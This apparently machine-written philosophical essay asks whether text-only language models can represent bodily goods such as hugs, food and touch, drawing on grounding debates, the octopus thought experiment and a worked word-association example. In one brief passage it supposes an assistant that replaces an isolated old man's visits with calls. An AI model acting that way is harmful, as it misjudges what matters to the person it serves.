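# Whether text-only learners can represent touch, food, movement and other bodily goods

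## Text-only learners, bodily goods and four senses of "represent"

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce language by processing enormous amounts of writing. Some of these models, called text-only learners here, have learned from writing alone. They have never touched, tasted or smelled anything, or moved a limb. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much of the world they can represent, particularly the things people know through their bodies.

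A text-only model's training data includes descriptions of hugs in novels, parenting advice, and complaints about relatives who squeeze too hard. The model could learn from these that people hug at airports and funerals, that a handshake is more formal and a cuddle usually longer, and that some people hate being hugged by strangers. It could write a convincing scene about a hug from a father who rarely gave one, but it has never been hugged. Whether it therefore lacks some knowledge of hugs, and whether that matters to anyone who relies on it, depends a good deal on what "represent" means.

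### How reading becomes numbers

The training text reaches the model as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to estimate a probability for every token that could follow. The training procedure compares this estimate with the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable in that context and the others less probable.

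Suppose a sentence begins "Grandma opened her arms and gave me a big", and the next word is "hug". The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the model gave "hug" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.5, it is about 0.7. The penalty depends only on this probability, so training rewards only better word prediction. GPT-3, a text-trained model from 2020, was trained this way on hundreds of billions of words.

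An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, sentence or image. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so "hug" should lie close to "embrace" and far from "invoice". A single number in the list seldom means anything on its own; the information is in the position of the whole list relative to other words' lists. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed embedding. In current language models, the embedding also depends on the surrounding sentence, which lets the model distinguish hugging a sister from a road that hugs the coast. Word embeddings build on the "distributional hypothesis", which linguists proposed in the 1950s and which holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears.

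Some of this structure is present in the text before any neural network processes it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of facts about geography and social life. They therefore don't call a structure "learned" if an equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. That rule is sensible for judging networks, but it matters less for the question of what text can teach. If the structure of touch is already in the word counts, a text-only learner can have it, however simple the method.

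### How researchers look inside

A model has no entry for "hug" that researchers can look up, but they can use a probe, a small model trained to read a property, such as colour or location, from another model's internal states. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict from a word's embedding how strongly people connect the word with touch, taste or movement. On words kept out of its training, the network did clearly better than guessing the average. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by altering the internal state and checking whether the output changes.

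The ratings that this probe had to predict are sensorimotor norms, which are average ratings of how much people experience each word's concept through each sense and each part of the body. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) reports them for 39,707 English words, based on ratings from 3,500 people. Raters answered questions such as "To what extent do you experience PIZZA" on scales from 0 to 5. Six scales cover the senses of touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception (sensing states inside the body, such as hunger). Five more cover action with the mouth and throat, the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the torso, and the rest of the head. About 18 people rated each word on the senses. Raters experienced "pizza" mainly through taste, "prickly" through touch, and "kick" through the foot and leg.

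In the norms, vision is the strongest sense for 74% of the words and touch for only 2%, so a model could do well on the average word while doing badly on touch. The scales measure how much a sense is involved, not how the experience feels or whether anyone wants it. "Hug" and "blister" are both touch words, and a model could match the human touch rating for every word in English without representing that people seek out hugs and avoid blisters.

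Comparing one scale at a time also misses how concepts relate to each other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) captures this by correlating two systems' distances between the same pairs of items. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Pasta and roses may both score high on smell, yet people consider pasta much more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes. The researchers therefore treat each word's ratings on all the sensory scales as one point in a space and measure the distance between every two words, separately for a person and for a model. They then check whether the two sets of distances fall in the same order. With *n* words there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, so a hundred words give 4,950.

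RSA uses only distances, so it can compare systems that have no units in common, such as a brain scan and a language model. But it also can't detect anything that doesn't affect those distances. Two systems could space pasta, noodles and roses identically without anything tying either system's points to actual pasta.

### What people leave out of writing

Text does not accurately reflect how often things happen. In a collection of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. A learner that judged frequency by these counts would conclude that murder is more than four times as common as hugging. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use these figures to illustrate reporting bias, the gap between how often things occur and how often people write about them. They attribute it partly to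 the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, and partly to people's preference for interesting subjects.

This could be a serious problem for learning about bodily life from text. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some knowledge is hardly ever stated, because it is innate or because people acquire it before they can talk, by physically interacting with the world. Their examples include the fact that people do things to get food or pleasure and to avoid suffering.

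But language models do more than count words, and writing can imply obvious facts that nobody states. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. "He left without hugging anyone" implies that a hug was expected. Gordon and Van Durme recommend mining such sentences. They also propose that people report more about what they value, even when it is unsurprising, so a text-only learner should find more about hugs than about, say, the feel of a sleeve on the forearm.

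Collecting more of the same writing is a less promising remedy. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a training set of billions of captioned images from the web, really describe where things are in relation to each other. People leave this out because a viewer can see it, so gathering more captions does not correct the omission. Annotators who were asked for more detail, however, produced two to three times as many descriptions involving position or counting. Adding pictures therefore does not automatically fill the gaps in text, at least when a model learns from pictures through their captions.

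### Bodily goods

A bodily good is something valuable that people get through the senses or the body, such as being held, eating or dancing. Touch, food, movement and physical presence are four broad kinds of bodily goods, and they make different demands on a learner. Touch includes a hand on the shoulder as well as a hug. Food involves taste, smell, texture, hunger and fullness. Movement is the good of using one's own body, which watching a dancer does not provide. Physical presence is having another person in the same room or the next chair, even without contact or conversation.

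A hug belongs to several of these families at once, so it is a useful example but awkward to measure. The Lancaster scales, which measure touch, food and movement reasonably well, cover a hug's touch and movement. They barely measure presence, because they have no scale for the company of another person.

### Four things "represent" can mean

Relational knowledge is knowing how a thing relates to other things, for example that orange lies between red and yellow. For the hug, it is knowing that a hug is more intimate than a handshake, resembles an embrace, and often follows bad news. Next-word training is well suited to producing this knowledge, since embeddings encode relations among words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this "relational grounding", where grounding means a connection between a symbol and something outside language. The label fits that definition awkwardly, since these links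 run only from words to other words. Their own reservation is that the name is not very descriptive, because every form of grounding is a relation of some kind.

Reference is the link by which a word or an internal state picks out a thing in the world. "Paris" picks out a city, and a model's internal state refers to hugs if it picks out actual events in which people put their arms around each other. It is not obvious that any amount of relational knowledge is enough for reference. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown characters. A thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable raises the same doubt about language models. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a reason to think that relations and reference may be connected. People use words to refer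 to things, this use leaves traces in the patterns of words, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

Acquaintance is knowing what an experience is like from having had it. Someone who has been hugged knows the pressure across the back, the warmth and the feeling of their shoulders dropping. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare language to a codebook that speaker and listener share, in which each word is an index to an entry. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, but the receiver holds the content of each entry, which comes from the senses. On this account, a model without sensors has an entry for "hug", but has inferred its content from neighbouring entries.

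Having a sensor does not guarantee acquaintance, though. A robot with pressure pads could link the word "hug" to a pattern of readings from its pads. Coelho Mollo and Millière would class this link as "sensorimotor grounding", but whether a hug felt like anything to the robot would remain an open question.

Valuation is representing how much a good matters and what would or would not replace it. Someone who can represent the value of a hug knows that a phone call is a poor substitute at a funeral, that a friend's hug may partly replace a sister's, and that a hug may be worth less than nothing to a person who dislikes touch. Valuation gets far less attention in the grounding literature than the other three senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic), and none of them concerns how much something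 matters to anyone.

A learner may have one of these without another. A baby is acquainted with being held long before it knows how holding relates to anything else. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other members of the community can tell them apart. Speakers can therefore refer to things they know very little about. A person with a lifelong shellfish allergy can know what the annual oyster dinner means to a spouse, which is valuation without acquaintance. Acquaintance without valuation is also possible, as when people who have been hugged all their lives, but never much cared for it, badly misjudge what a hug is worth to someone else.

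### Why it matters, and what current models take in

AI systems learn much of what they know about human values from text, and they may serve a good badly if they represent it badly. Imagine an assistant that arranges the week of an old man who lives alone. Messages and calls are easy to schedule and count. If the assistant represents a visit mainly as an inefficient way to deliver conversation, it will replace visits with calls, even though every sentence in its plan may be true. This is a failure of valuation. Whether acquaintance matters in practice therefore depends largely on whether a learner can get valuation right without it. The spouse with the allergy apparently does, but that spouse has enjoyed other dinners.

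By late 2026 the leading models are multimodal. They are trained on images, sound or other data as well as text, so they are no longer text-only learners in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the abilities that improved in the new models. *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists text and images as inputs of that Google model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a model that makes and edits video, also lists audio and video files as inputs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page, the company's smaller open models all accept text and images, and some sizes also accept audio.

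None of Google's input lists includes touch, taste, smell or the sense of one's own movement. Robotics is a partial exception, since Xie and Alanwar describe some systems that convert a robot's actions into tokens alongside its images and instructions. The models that most people use still learn about these senses almost entirely through words, so for bodily goods they are in much the same position as a text-only learner. A video can show how long two people hug, and its soundtrack may record one of them crying, but the model can learn how the hug felt to them only if somebody wrote it down.

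## The argument that text alone cannot carry meaning

The case against text-only learners is older than today's language models. In 1990, an influential theory treated the mind as a symbol system, a set of arbitrary tokens that a machine rearranges by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can read meaning into the results, as they do with a pocket calculator, but the rules never use that meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how such tokens could mean anything to the system itself.

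Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary comes in two versions. In the easier one, the learner already speaks another language. The task is still very difficult, but cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in much the same position, and Harnad credits their success to their first language and their experience of the world. In the harder version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought this version was impossible and closer to the actual situation of a purely symbolic machine. It is also closer to the situation of a text-only learner.

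Harnad built on the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines following rules for answering Chinese messages so well that outsiders take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands no Chinese. He thought that adding cameras and microphones would not help because they would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes his view.

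Harnad was more hopeful about sensors. In his proposal, a system first keeps rough copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which let it tell one horse from another. From these copies it learns the features that separate horses from donkeys and mules, and it attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once some names are tied to the senses in this way, the system can combine them to learn new ones, such as "zebra" from "a horse with stripes", without having seen one.

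As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Harnad aimed his challenge only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's covers neural networks too. Harnad saw neural networks as a good candidate for the part of the system that learns the features of horses. His challenge still applies to text-only language models, although they are neural networks, because he wanted the network to connect names to sensory input and theirs receives only text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accordingly applies the problem to text itself, treating it as no better grounded than any other symbols.

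### How few grounded words would be enough

Harnad and his colleagues later made the dictionary example quantitative by treating a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*). A learner can pick up a new word once they know every word in its definition.

One toy dictionary of 15 words defines "apple" as "red fruit", "fruit" as "eatable thing", "eatable" as "good", "good" as "not bad" and "bad" as "not good". A learner who already knows "bad", "light", "not", "or" and "thing" can work out the other ten words. From "not bad" the learner gets "good", then "eatable", then "fruit". From "not light" the learner gets "dark", then "colour", which is "dark or light", then "red", which is a dark colour. "Red" and "fruit" together give "apple". But this knowledge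 can be very thin. The dictionary also defines "tomato" as "red fruit", so someone who had mastered every entry couldn't tell a tomato from an apple.

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, ran the analysis on four English dictionaries. When they repeatedly removed every word that no remaining definition used, about a tenth of each dictionary was left. The smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions was about 1% of each dictionary: 373 words for Cambridge, 452 for Longman, 1,396 for Merriam-Webster and 1,094 for WordNet. For the last two, which are the larger dictionaries, the researchers found only sets close to the smallest possible. They also used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order, so a real reader would probably need more words.

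The words at the bottom were only partly the concrete ones one might expect, such as "milk" and "hand". Each dictionary's large interlinked core was about as concrete as the words at the edge, although people learn the core words younger and use them more often. Small clusters of words around the core were more concrete than either. Every smallest set drew on both the core and these clusters.

A set of grounded words is sufficient only if it includes at least one word from every loop of definitions, which Blondin Massé and colleagues prove. That has a consequence for bodily goods. Suppose a dictionary defines "sweet" as "tasting like sugar" and "sugar" as "a sweet powder". Someone who has grounded every colour and shape word in English, but neither of these two, can't get out of the loop. Adding a camera to a text-only learner therefore might not help it with taste. (Ordinary writing contains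 far more about sugar than any dictionary entry does, and these studies don't test what a learner could get from all of that.)

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think that words can define anything except new sensations. People have to see a new colour or smell a new odour to know what its name refers to. The same goes for some feelings. English speakers can learn "Schadenfreude" from "glee at another's misfortune", but only if they already know glee from direct experience. Much of what people enjoy in food and touch seems to fall under this exception.

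### Meaning as a relation

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the argument to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for "natural language understanding"), start with definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by using some form, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, then meaning is a relation

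*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

which is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. To understand *e* is to recover *i* from it.

The same words can serve different intents, so "Climbing towards NLU" adds a second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, the part that stays the same wherever people use the expression. The conventional meaning of "I could do with a hug" is that a hug would do the speaker good. At a funeral, the speaker probably intends to get one. In a text message from a business trip, the speaker may intend to let someone know that the meeting went badly. The listener uses *s* and what they know about the situation and the speaker's state of mind to try to work out the intent *i*. Like *M*, *C* connects language to something outside it, because a conventional meaning needs an interpretation,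 for instance a way to check whether it is true of the world.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Meaning pairs expressions with something that isn't language.
2. The training data of a language model contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough signal for a learner to work out what they are paired with.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn *M* or *C*.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, since step 1 is a definition and step 2 is true of text-only learners because that is what the term means. If a language has ten expressions for ten intents, one each, a bare list of the expressions is compatible with 10!, or 3,628,800, ways of matching them up. A body of text also contains order, frequency and context, any of which might rule out some of the matchings. Bender and Koller claim that these never rule out enough, however much text there is.

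### The octopus

They illustrate the claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

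Most of A's messages are small talk about the day, and Bender and Koller accept that O might be able to answer them. People send such messages mainly for company, so a reply only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it could be better. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult and try it out. It may have noticed that these words turn up in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B used to greet messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!" If O sends the same reply, A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that all the meaning in this reply comes from A, who assumes the sender means something by it because people who send English sentences usually do.

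Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The answer has to work with real sticks against a real bear, and O can't get it from past replies. O would fail, although Bender and Koller note that the bear might kill A before A notices the deception.

Much of what people write to each other about bodily goods resembles the thought experiment's small talk more than its request for help with a bear. O could learn to send "I wish I could give you a hug" at the right moments, and A might be comforted. But if A asked how to hold a newborn who won't stop crying, O would need to connect words to physical things, as it would with A's question about the catapult.

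The story also treats all words about the world alike, because O has never encountered a hug, a rope or a nail. If the argument works, it works for every word that refers to something, and a text-only learner is no worse off with touch and food than with ropes and nails. Anyone who thinks bodily goods are a special problem for such learners needs a further reason, such as the exception Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues make for sensations.

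### Java without outputs, and photographs without captions

Bender and Koller also give two simpler cases, which are useful because readers of the octopus story tend to argue about what an octopus could do. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but the data doesn't show what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks the model to execute a program and report the output. Here the meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the training data leaves out.

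The other case uses English. A model trains on English text and also has a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The test shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. (Researchers have since run experiments that try to match words with images without any labels.)

Bender and Koller deliberately call both tests "ridiculous". It seems unfair to ask for something that the training left out, and they want readers to notice what that was.

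They add evidence from children, who don't seem to learn a language just by overhearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from recordings. Toddlers pick up a new word more readily when an adult is attending to the same object. This evidence supports the argument less than it first appears to. Television has pictures, so the Dutch children had more than form and still didn't learn German. This suggests that children need interaction, but it is little evidence about what can be learned from form alone. Language models become fluent from the kind of passive exposure that fails with children, so it is risky to infer the models' limits from the children's.

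Bender and Koller concede that a learner could in principle learn the meaning of Java from the unit tests on GitHub. These tests check whether a program gives the expected output for a given input. But they argue that the learner could do this only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form. The first claim is doubtful, because a next-word predictor can improve its predictions by computing what a test expects without being told what a unit test is.

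The second concession is about translation. Some systems learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those that learn from paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That would preserve their thesis, but it would mean that translation is not a good test of understanding, as many people would have thought it was.

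### How much assertions can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically how much a learner could get from an unlimited supply of clues like the unit tests. Programmers write lines like `assert x == 3` because they expect them to hold, so a large body of code contains a lot of information about which expressions are equal. English has looser equivalents. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can infer that the two descriptions refer to one animal, as long as people mostly write what is true.

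The learner in Merrill and colleagues' model gets more help than any real text could give. It can query an oracle that correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but it never sees the values themselves. It must use the oracle's answers to build a representation of each expression. A separate program, without access to the oracle, then uses two representations to determine whether the expressions are equal in any context where both can occur. If the program is always right, they say the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

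They prove that this is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property they call strong transparency. In a language of simple sums, the learner represents "2+2" by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asking the oracle whether each is equal to "2+2". The first that is equal is "4", so the learner files "2+2" under "4". It files "1+3" there too, and "2+3" under "5". The search always ends because every expression is equal to itself. Two expressions are equal exactly when the learner has filed them in the same place, so it gets every equation right without knowing that a dog has four legs, or that "4" has anything to do with counting. In the terms of the previous section, it has complete relational knowledge of equality but no reference.

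Much of language isn't transparent in this way, because the value of an expression like "my sister" or "it" changes with the context. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can be uncomputable for such languages, meaning no procedure can get every case right. Their proof uses short Python programs that compare a number with a hidden constant, but the same argument works with a household example. Suppose that in one family a hug is welcome if it lasts less than *M* seconds. Nobody ever states *M*, and there may be no limit. The learner can pick any length *n* and ask whether "this hug is welcome" is true.

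The learner asks about hugs of 5, 100 and 10,000 seconds, and the answer is yes each time. The family could still have a limit of 10,001 seconds, or no limit. Both kinds of family would have given the same answers, so the learner must represent them in the same way, even though they disagree about a hug of 10,001 seconds. More questions only move the problem to longer hugs. A learner that stops after any finite number of questions will therefore be wrong about some family.

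This is a real impossibility result, but I think it supports Bender and Koller less than it might seem to, because giving the learner a body wouldn't overcome it either.

A child in this family who receives real hugs still receives only a finite number, so the child can't rule out a limit just beyond the longest one. Everyone who doesn't already know *M* has this problem, because they have finite evidence about an unlimited range of cases. The standard is also very strict, since a single error anywhere counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have an upper bound, the learner can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range. For hugs of up to a million seconds, that takes about 20 questions. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect the extra complexity of English to make emulation harder.

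### The bear and later models

Bender and Koller gave their bear-attack scenario to GPT-2, a text-trained model from 2019. One completion was advice to punch the bear and run to the store. When the prompt made Crocodile Dundee the adviser, the advice was "Just hug it and die." They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They wrote that GPT-2 could not solve such problems, and that they would argue the same of "any pure LM" (language model).

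The arithmetic prediction failed quickly. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 within months of their paper. GPT-3 got the sums right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Current assistants answer both kinds of question easily, but they are a weaker test of what can be learned from text alone. Most have also learned from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller could fairly count both as more than form.

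Bender and Koller's argument includes a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Michael observes that this prediction is weak because it requires only that some such test exists, so passing any particular test can't refute it. He reads the catapult and the bear as illustrations of what O's training lacks, and thinks that people who treat them as tests miss the point. Still, Bender and Koller named a specific task that they thought no pure language model could do, and text-trained models did it, which weakens their prediction.

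GPT-2's failures were poor evidence. As Michael points out, GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a story in which someone punches a bear is a plausible web page. A model can contain information that doesn't appear in its most probable continuation. For example, "pigs fly" may be more common in print than "pigs walk". But GPT-3's success with the bear doesn't show much either. Bears are a popular subject, so GPT-3 may have recalled the usual advice about them, which is different from improvising a weapon out of two sticks.

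Sceptics risk changing the standard whenever a system meets it. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that were supposed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She said it would mean the challenge was not the test they had thought it was. Her answer was reasonable, since systems later scored over 90% while still failing simpler checks of understanding. But as Michael says, no evidence can persuade a sceptic who gives that answer every time.

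The other claim rests on the definition of meaning. If understanding an expression means connecting it to something outside language, a learner without such a connection doesn't understand it, however good its advice about bears. No result with GPT-3 or any later model can count against this. But the claim then predicts nothing about what the learner will write, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether an assistant will schedule an old man's visits sensibly.

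The argument also depends on step 3, which the definition doesn't establish. Scientists regularly use the data they have to learn about things they can't reach. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to the astronomers who worked out the motions of the planets, which they couldn't touch or move. Many theories fitted their observations, including elaborate ones that put the Earth at the centre, and a preference for simpler theories helped them choose. O could likewise consider every theory of the world above the water and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. Bender and Koller had argued that O would have to memorise infinitely many replies to do arithmetic. Guerzhoy thinks they were wrong because they overlooked this possibility, since a learner that has found the rule for addition doesn't need to memorise sums.

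The comparison is weak in one respect. Astronomers could see the planets they were trying to explain, whereas O observes only the messages. Guerzhoy partly addresses this in some questions for students. An octopus feels the tides and can tell day from night, so it might notice that certain words are more common at high tide and reason from there to the moon and to physics. That reasoning starts from a sensation, so it is grounding in Harnad's sense. Guerzhoy then asks whether constants such as π could serve the same purpose for an octopus that shared no experience with A and B. If they could, it would be because the pattern of relations in the messages fits only one world, which is what those who think relations are enough have to show.

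### Grounding borrowed from people

If text-only learners have no direct connection to the world, their successes need an explanation. One possible explanation is that they are connected to it through the people who wrote the text. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) make a similar argument, that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it.

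They map two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, the person consults something people have written and interprets it. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model returns a string of tokens, and the person interprets that string. People also have a third connection to the world, direct experience, which the model lacks. Anything the model gets right about hugs comes from people who have hugged and written about it, and a human reader, like A in the octopus story, then turns its tokens back into claims about hugs.

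Floridi and colleagues also define when a model's answer is good enough. For a person in situation *h*, let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable sources, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) the claims that the person takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

so that it contains nothing the ideal reader couldn't have found. Any claim outside that set is a hallucination. This standard measures support and not truth. A lucky guess is a hallucination even if it is correct, and a false claim is sound if the sources support it. Suppose that the best available writing on nutrition discusses meals almost entirely in terms of health. A model could report it faithfully, with no hallucinations at all, and still give a poor idea of what dinner is worth to the people eating it.

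People do this all the time, although the word "circumvent" makes it sound like a trick. Putnam could refer to elms because others could identify them, and someone who has never seen a yak relies on those who have. By the dictionary counts, a reader could in principle borrow about 99% of the vocabulary this way if experience had supplied the rest. A text-only learner has to borrow the last 1% as well. This difference is serious for bodily goods because words like "warm" and "sweet" are likely to be among those people learn by feeling and tasting.

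## The argument that relations among words are enough

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects that definition, objecting that Bender and Koller assume, but never show, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both mean something, although nobody can point to justice and no perpetual motion machine can exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet people once took them for two different objects.

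Their alternative is conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's content lies largely in its relations to other concepts. For example, the equation *f* = *ma* ties force, mass and acceleration to one another without exactly defining any of them. Most people have only a vague idea of what mass ultimately is, but they still make sense when they say a lorry has more of it than a bicycle.

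Another example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, or be larger than a house for posting very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the word "stamp", so they can't have learned a list of possible stamps. Roughly, they learned that a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, everyone knew at once that they could use one to buy stamps.

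On this theory, a system's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to each other, so nobody can identify them from its training data alone. A model that assigns high probability to people sticking stamps on letters to have them delivered already has part of the concept of a stamp. Meaning also comes in degrees. People meant something by "water" before they knew about H₂O, and chemistry enriched that concept. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters only for some concepts.

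*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that the theory fits logical words best, because they don't refer to things in the world. Someone who infers "A and B" from "A" and "B", and infers "A" from "A and B", has arguably learned all there is to know about "and".

The stamp is also a favourable example because anything that does a stamp's job is a stamp. "Sweet" is different because it depends on how something tastes. If a town served salt cakes at birthdays, gave children salt as a treat and called kind people "salty", salt would have much of the role of sweetness there, but it still wouldn't taste sweet. "Hug" is somewhere in between, since two divers in thick suits can hug each other, but a hug sent by text message only expresses a kind thought.

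A defender can answer that the role of "sweet" includes its links to sensation, such as people's readiness to use the word when sugar touches the tongue. Piantadosi and Hill similarly agree that the octopus is missing parts of a concept's role, such as physical appearance. But on this view, text supplies only part of the role, and probably leaves out more of "sweet" than of "stamp".

### How the world gets into word counts

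*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) adopts the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's explanation of why text should contain the structure of the world. People who describe a hiking trip use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because they came across those things together, so the words end up close together in a language model. Ramidi and Scharp stress that this is a causal chain, in which patterns in things cause patterns in experience, which cause patterns in writing.

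Piantadosi and Hill, like Guerzhoy, compare this kind of learning to astronomy. They argue that a learner can infer human concepts from the text those concepts produced, just as astronomers can infer gravity from the movements it produces in the moon.

A language model has to learn some relations among words, because it can't memorise every sequence of them. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that a table of probabilities for every ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 words could need 10⁵⁰ entries. Embeddings avoid this by giving related words similar vectors. What the model learns from "a silky scarf" then also affects its predictions about "a satiny scarf", which it may never have encountered.

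### An order that nobody stated

A small example with invented numbers shows how relations among words can emerge from counting. Suppose a program counts how often each of five texture adjectives appears near each of four nouns in a collection of text.

| | bark | cliff | pebble | ribbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grainy | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| jagged | 5 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| rough | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| silky | 2 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
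| smooth | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Raw counts partly reflect how common each word is, so the program converts them into association scores. The usual score is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log₂ [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*)) ].

Here each adjective occurs 20 times and each noun 25 times in 100 pairs, so the expected count in every cell by chance is 20 × 25 / 100 = 5. "Silky" occurs with "ribbon" 12 times, for a score of log₂(12/5) = 1.26. It occurs with "cliff" once, for a score of log₂(1/5) = −2.32.

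Each adjective now has four scores, which the program can treat as coordinates. "Silky" is at (−1.32, −2.32, 0, 1.26) and "smooth" is at (−0.74, −1.32, 0.85, 0.26). The distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is 1.75. The program calculates the other distances the same way.

| | silky | smooth | grainy | rough | jagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silky | 0 | 1.75 | 3.02 | 4.31 | 5.40 |
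| smooth | 1.75 | 0 | 1.64 | 3.17 | 4.31 |
| grainy | 3.02 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 | 3.02 |
| rough | 4.31 | 3.17 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.75 |
| jagged | 5.40 | 4.31 | 3.02 | 1.75 | 0 |

"Silky" and "jagged" are farthest apart, with "smooth," "grainy" and "rough" between them in that order. No sentence in the collection has to state this order, or even contain two of the adjectives. The order comes from people who had handled ribbons and bark and chose adjectives to match how those things felt.

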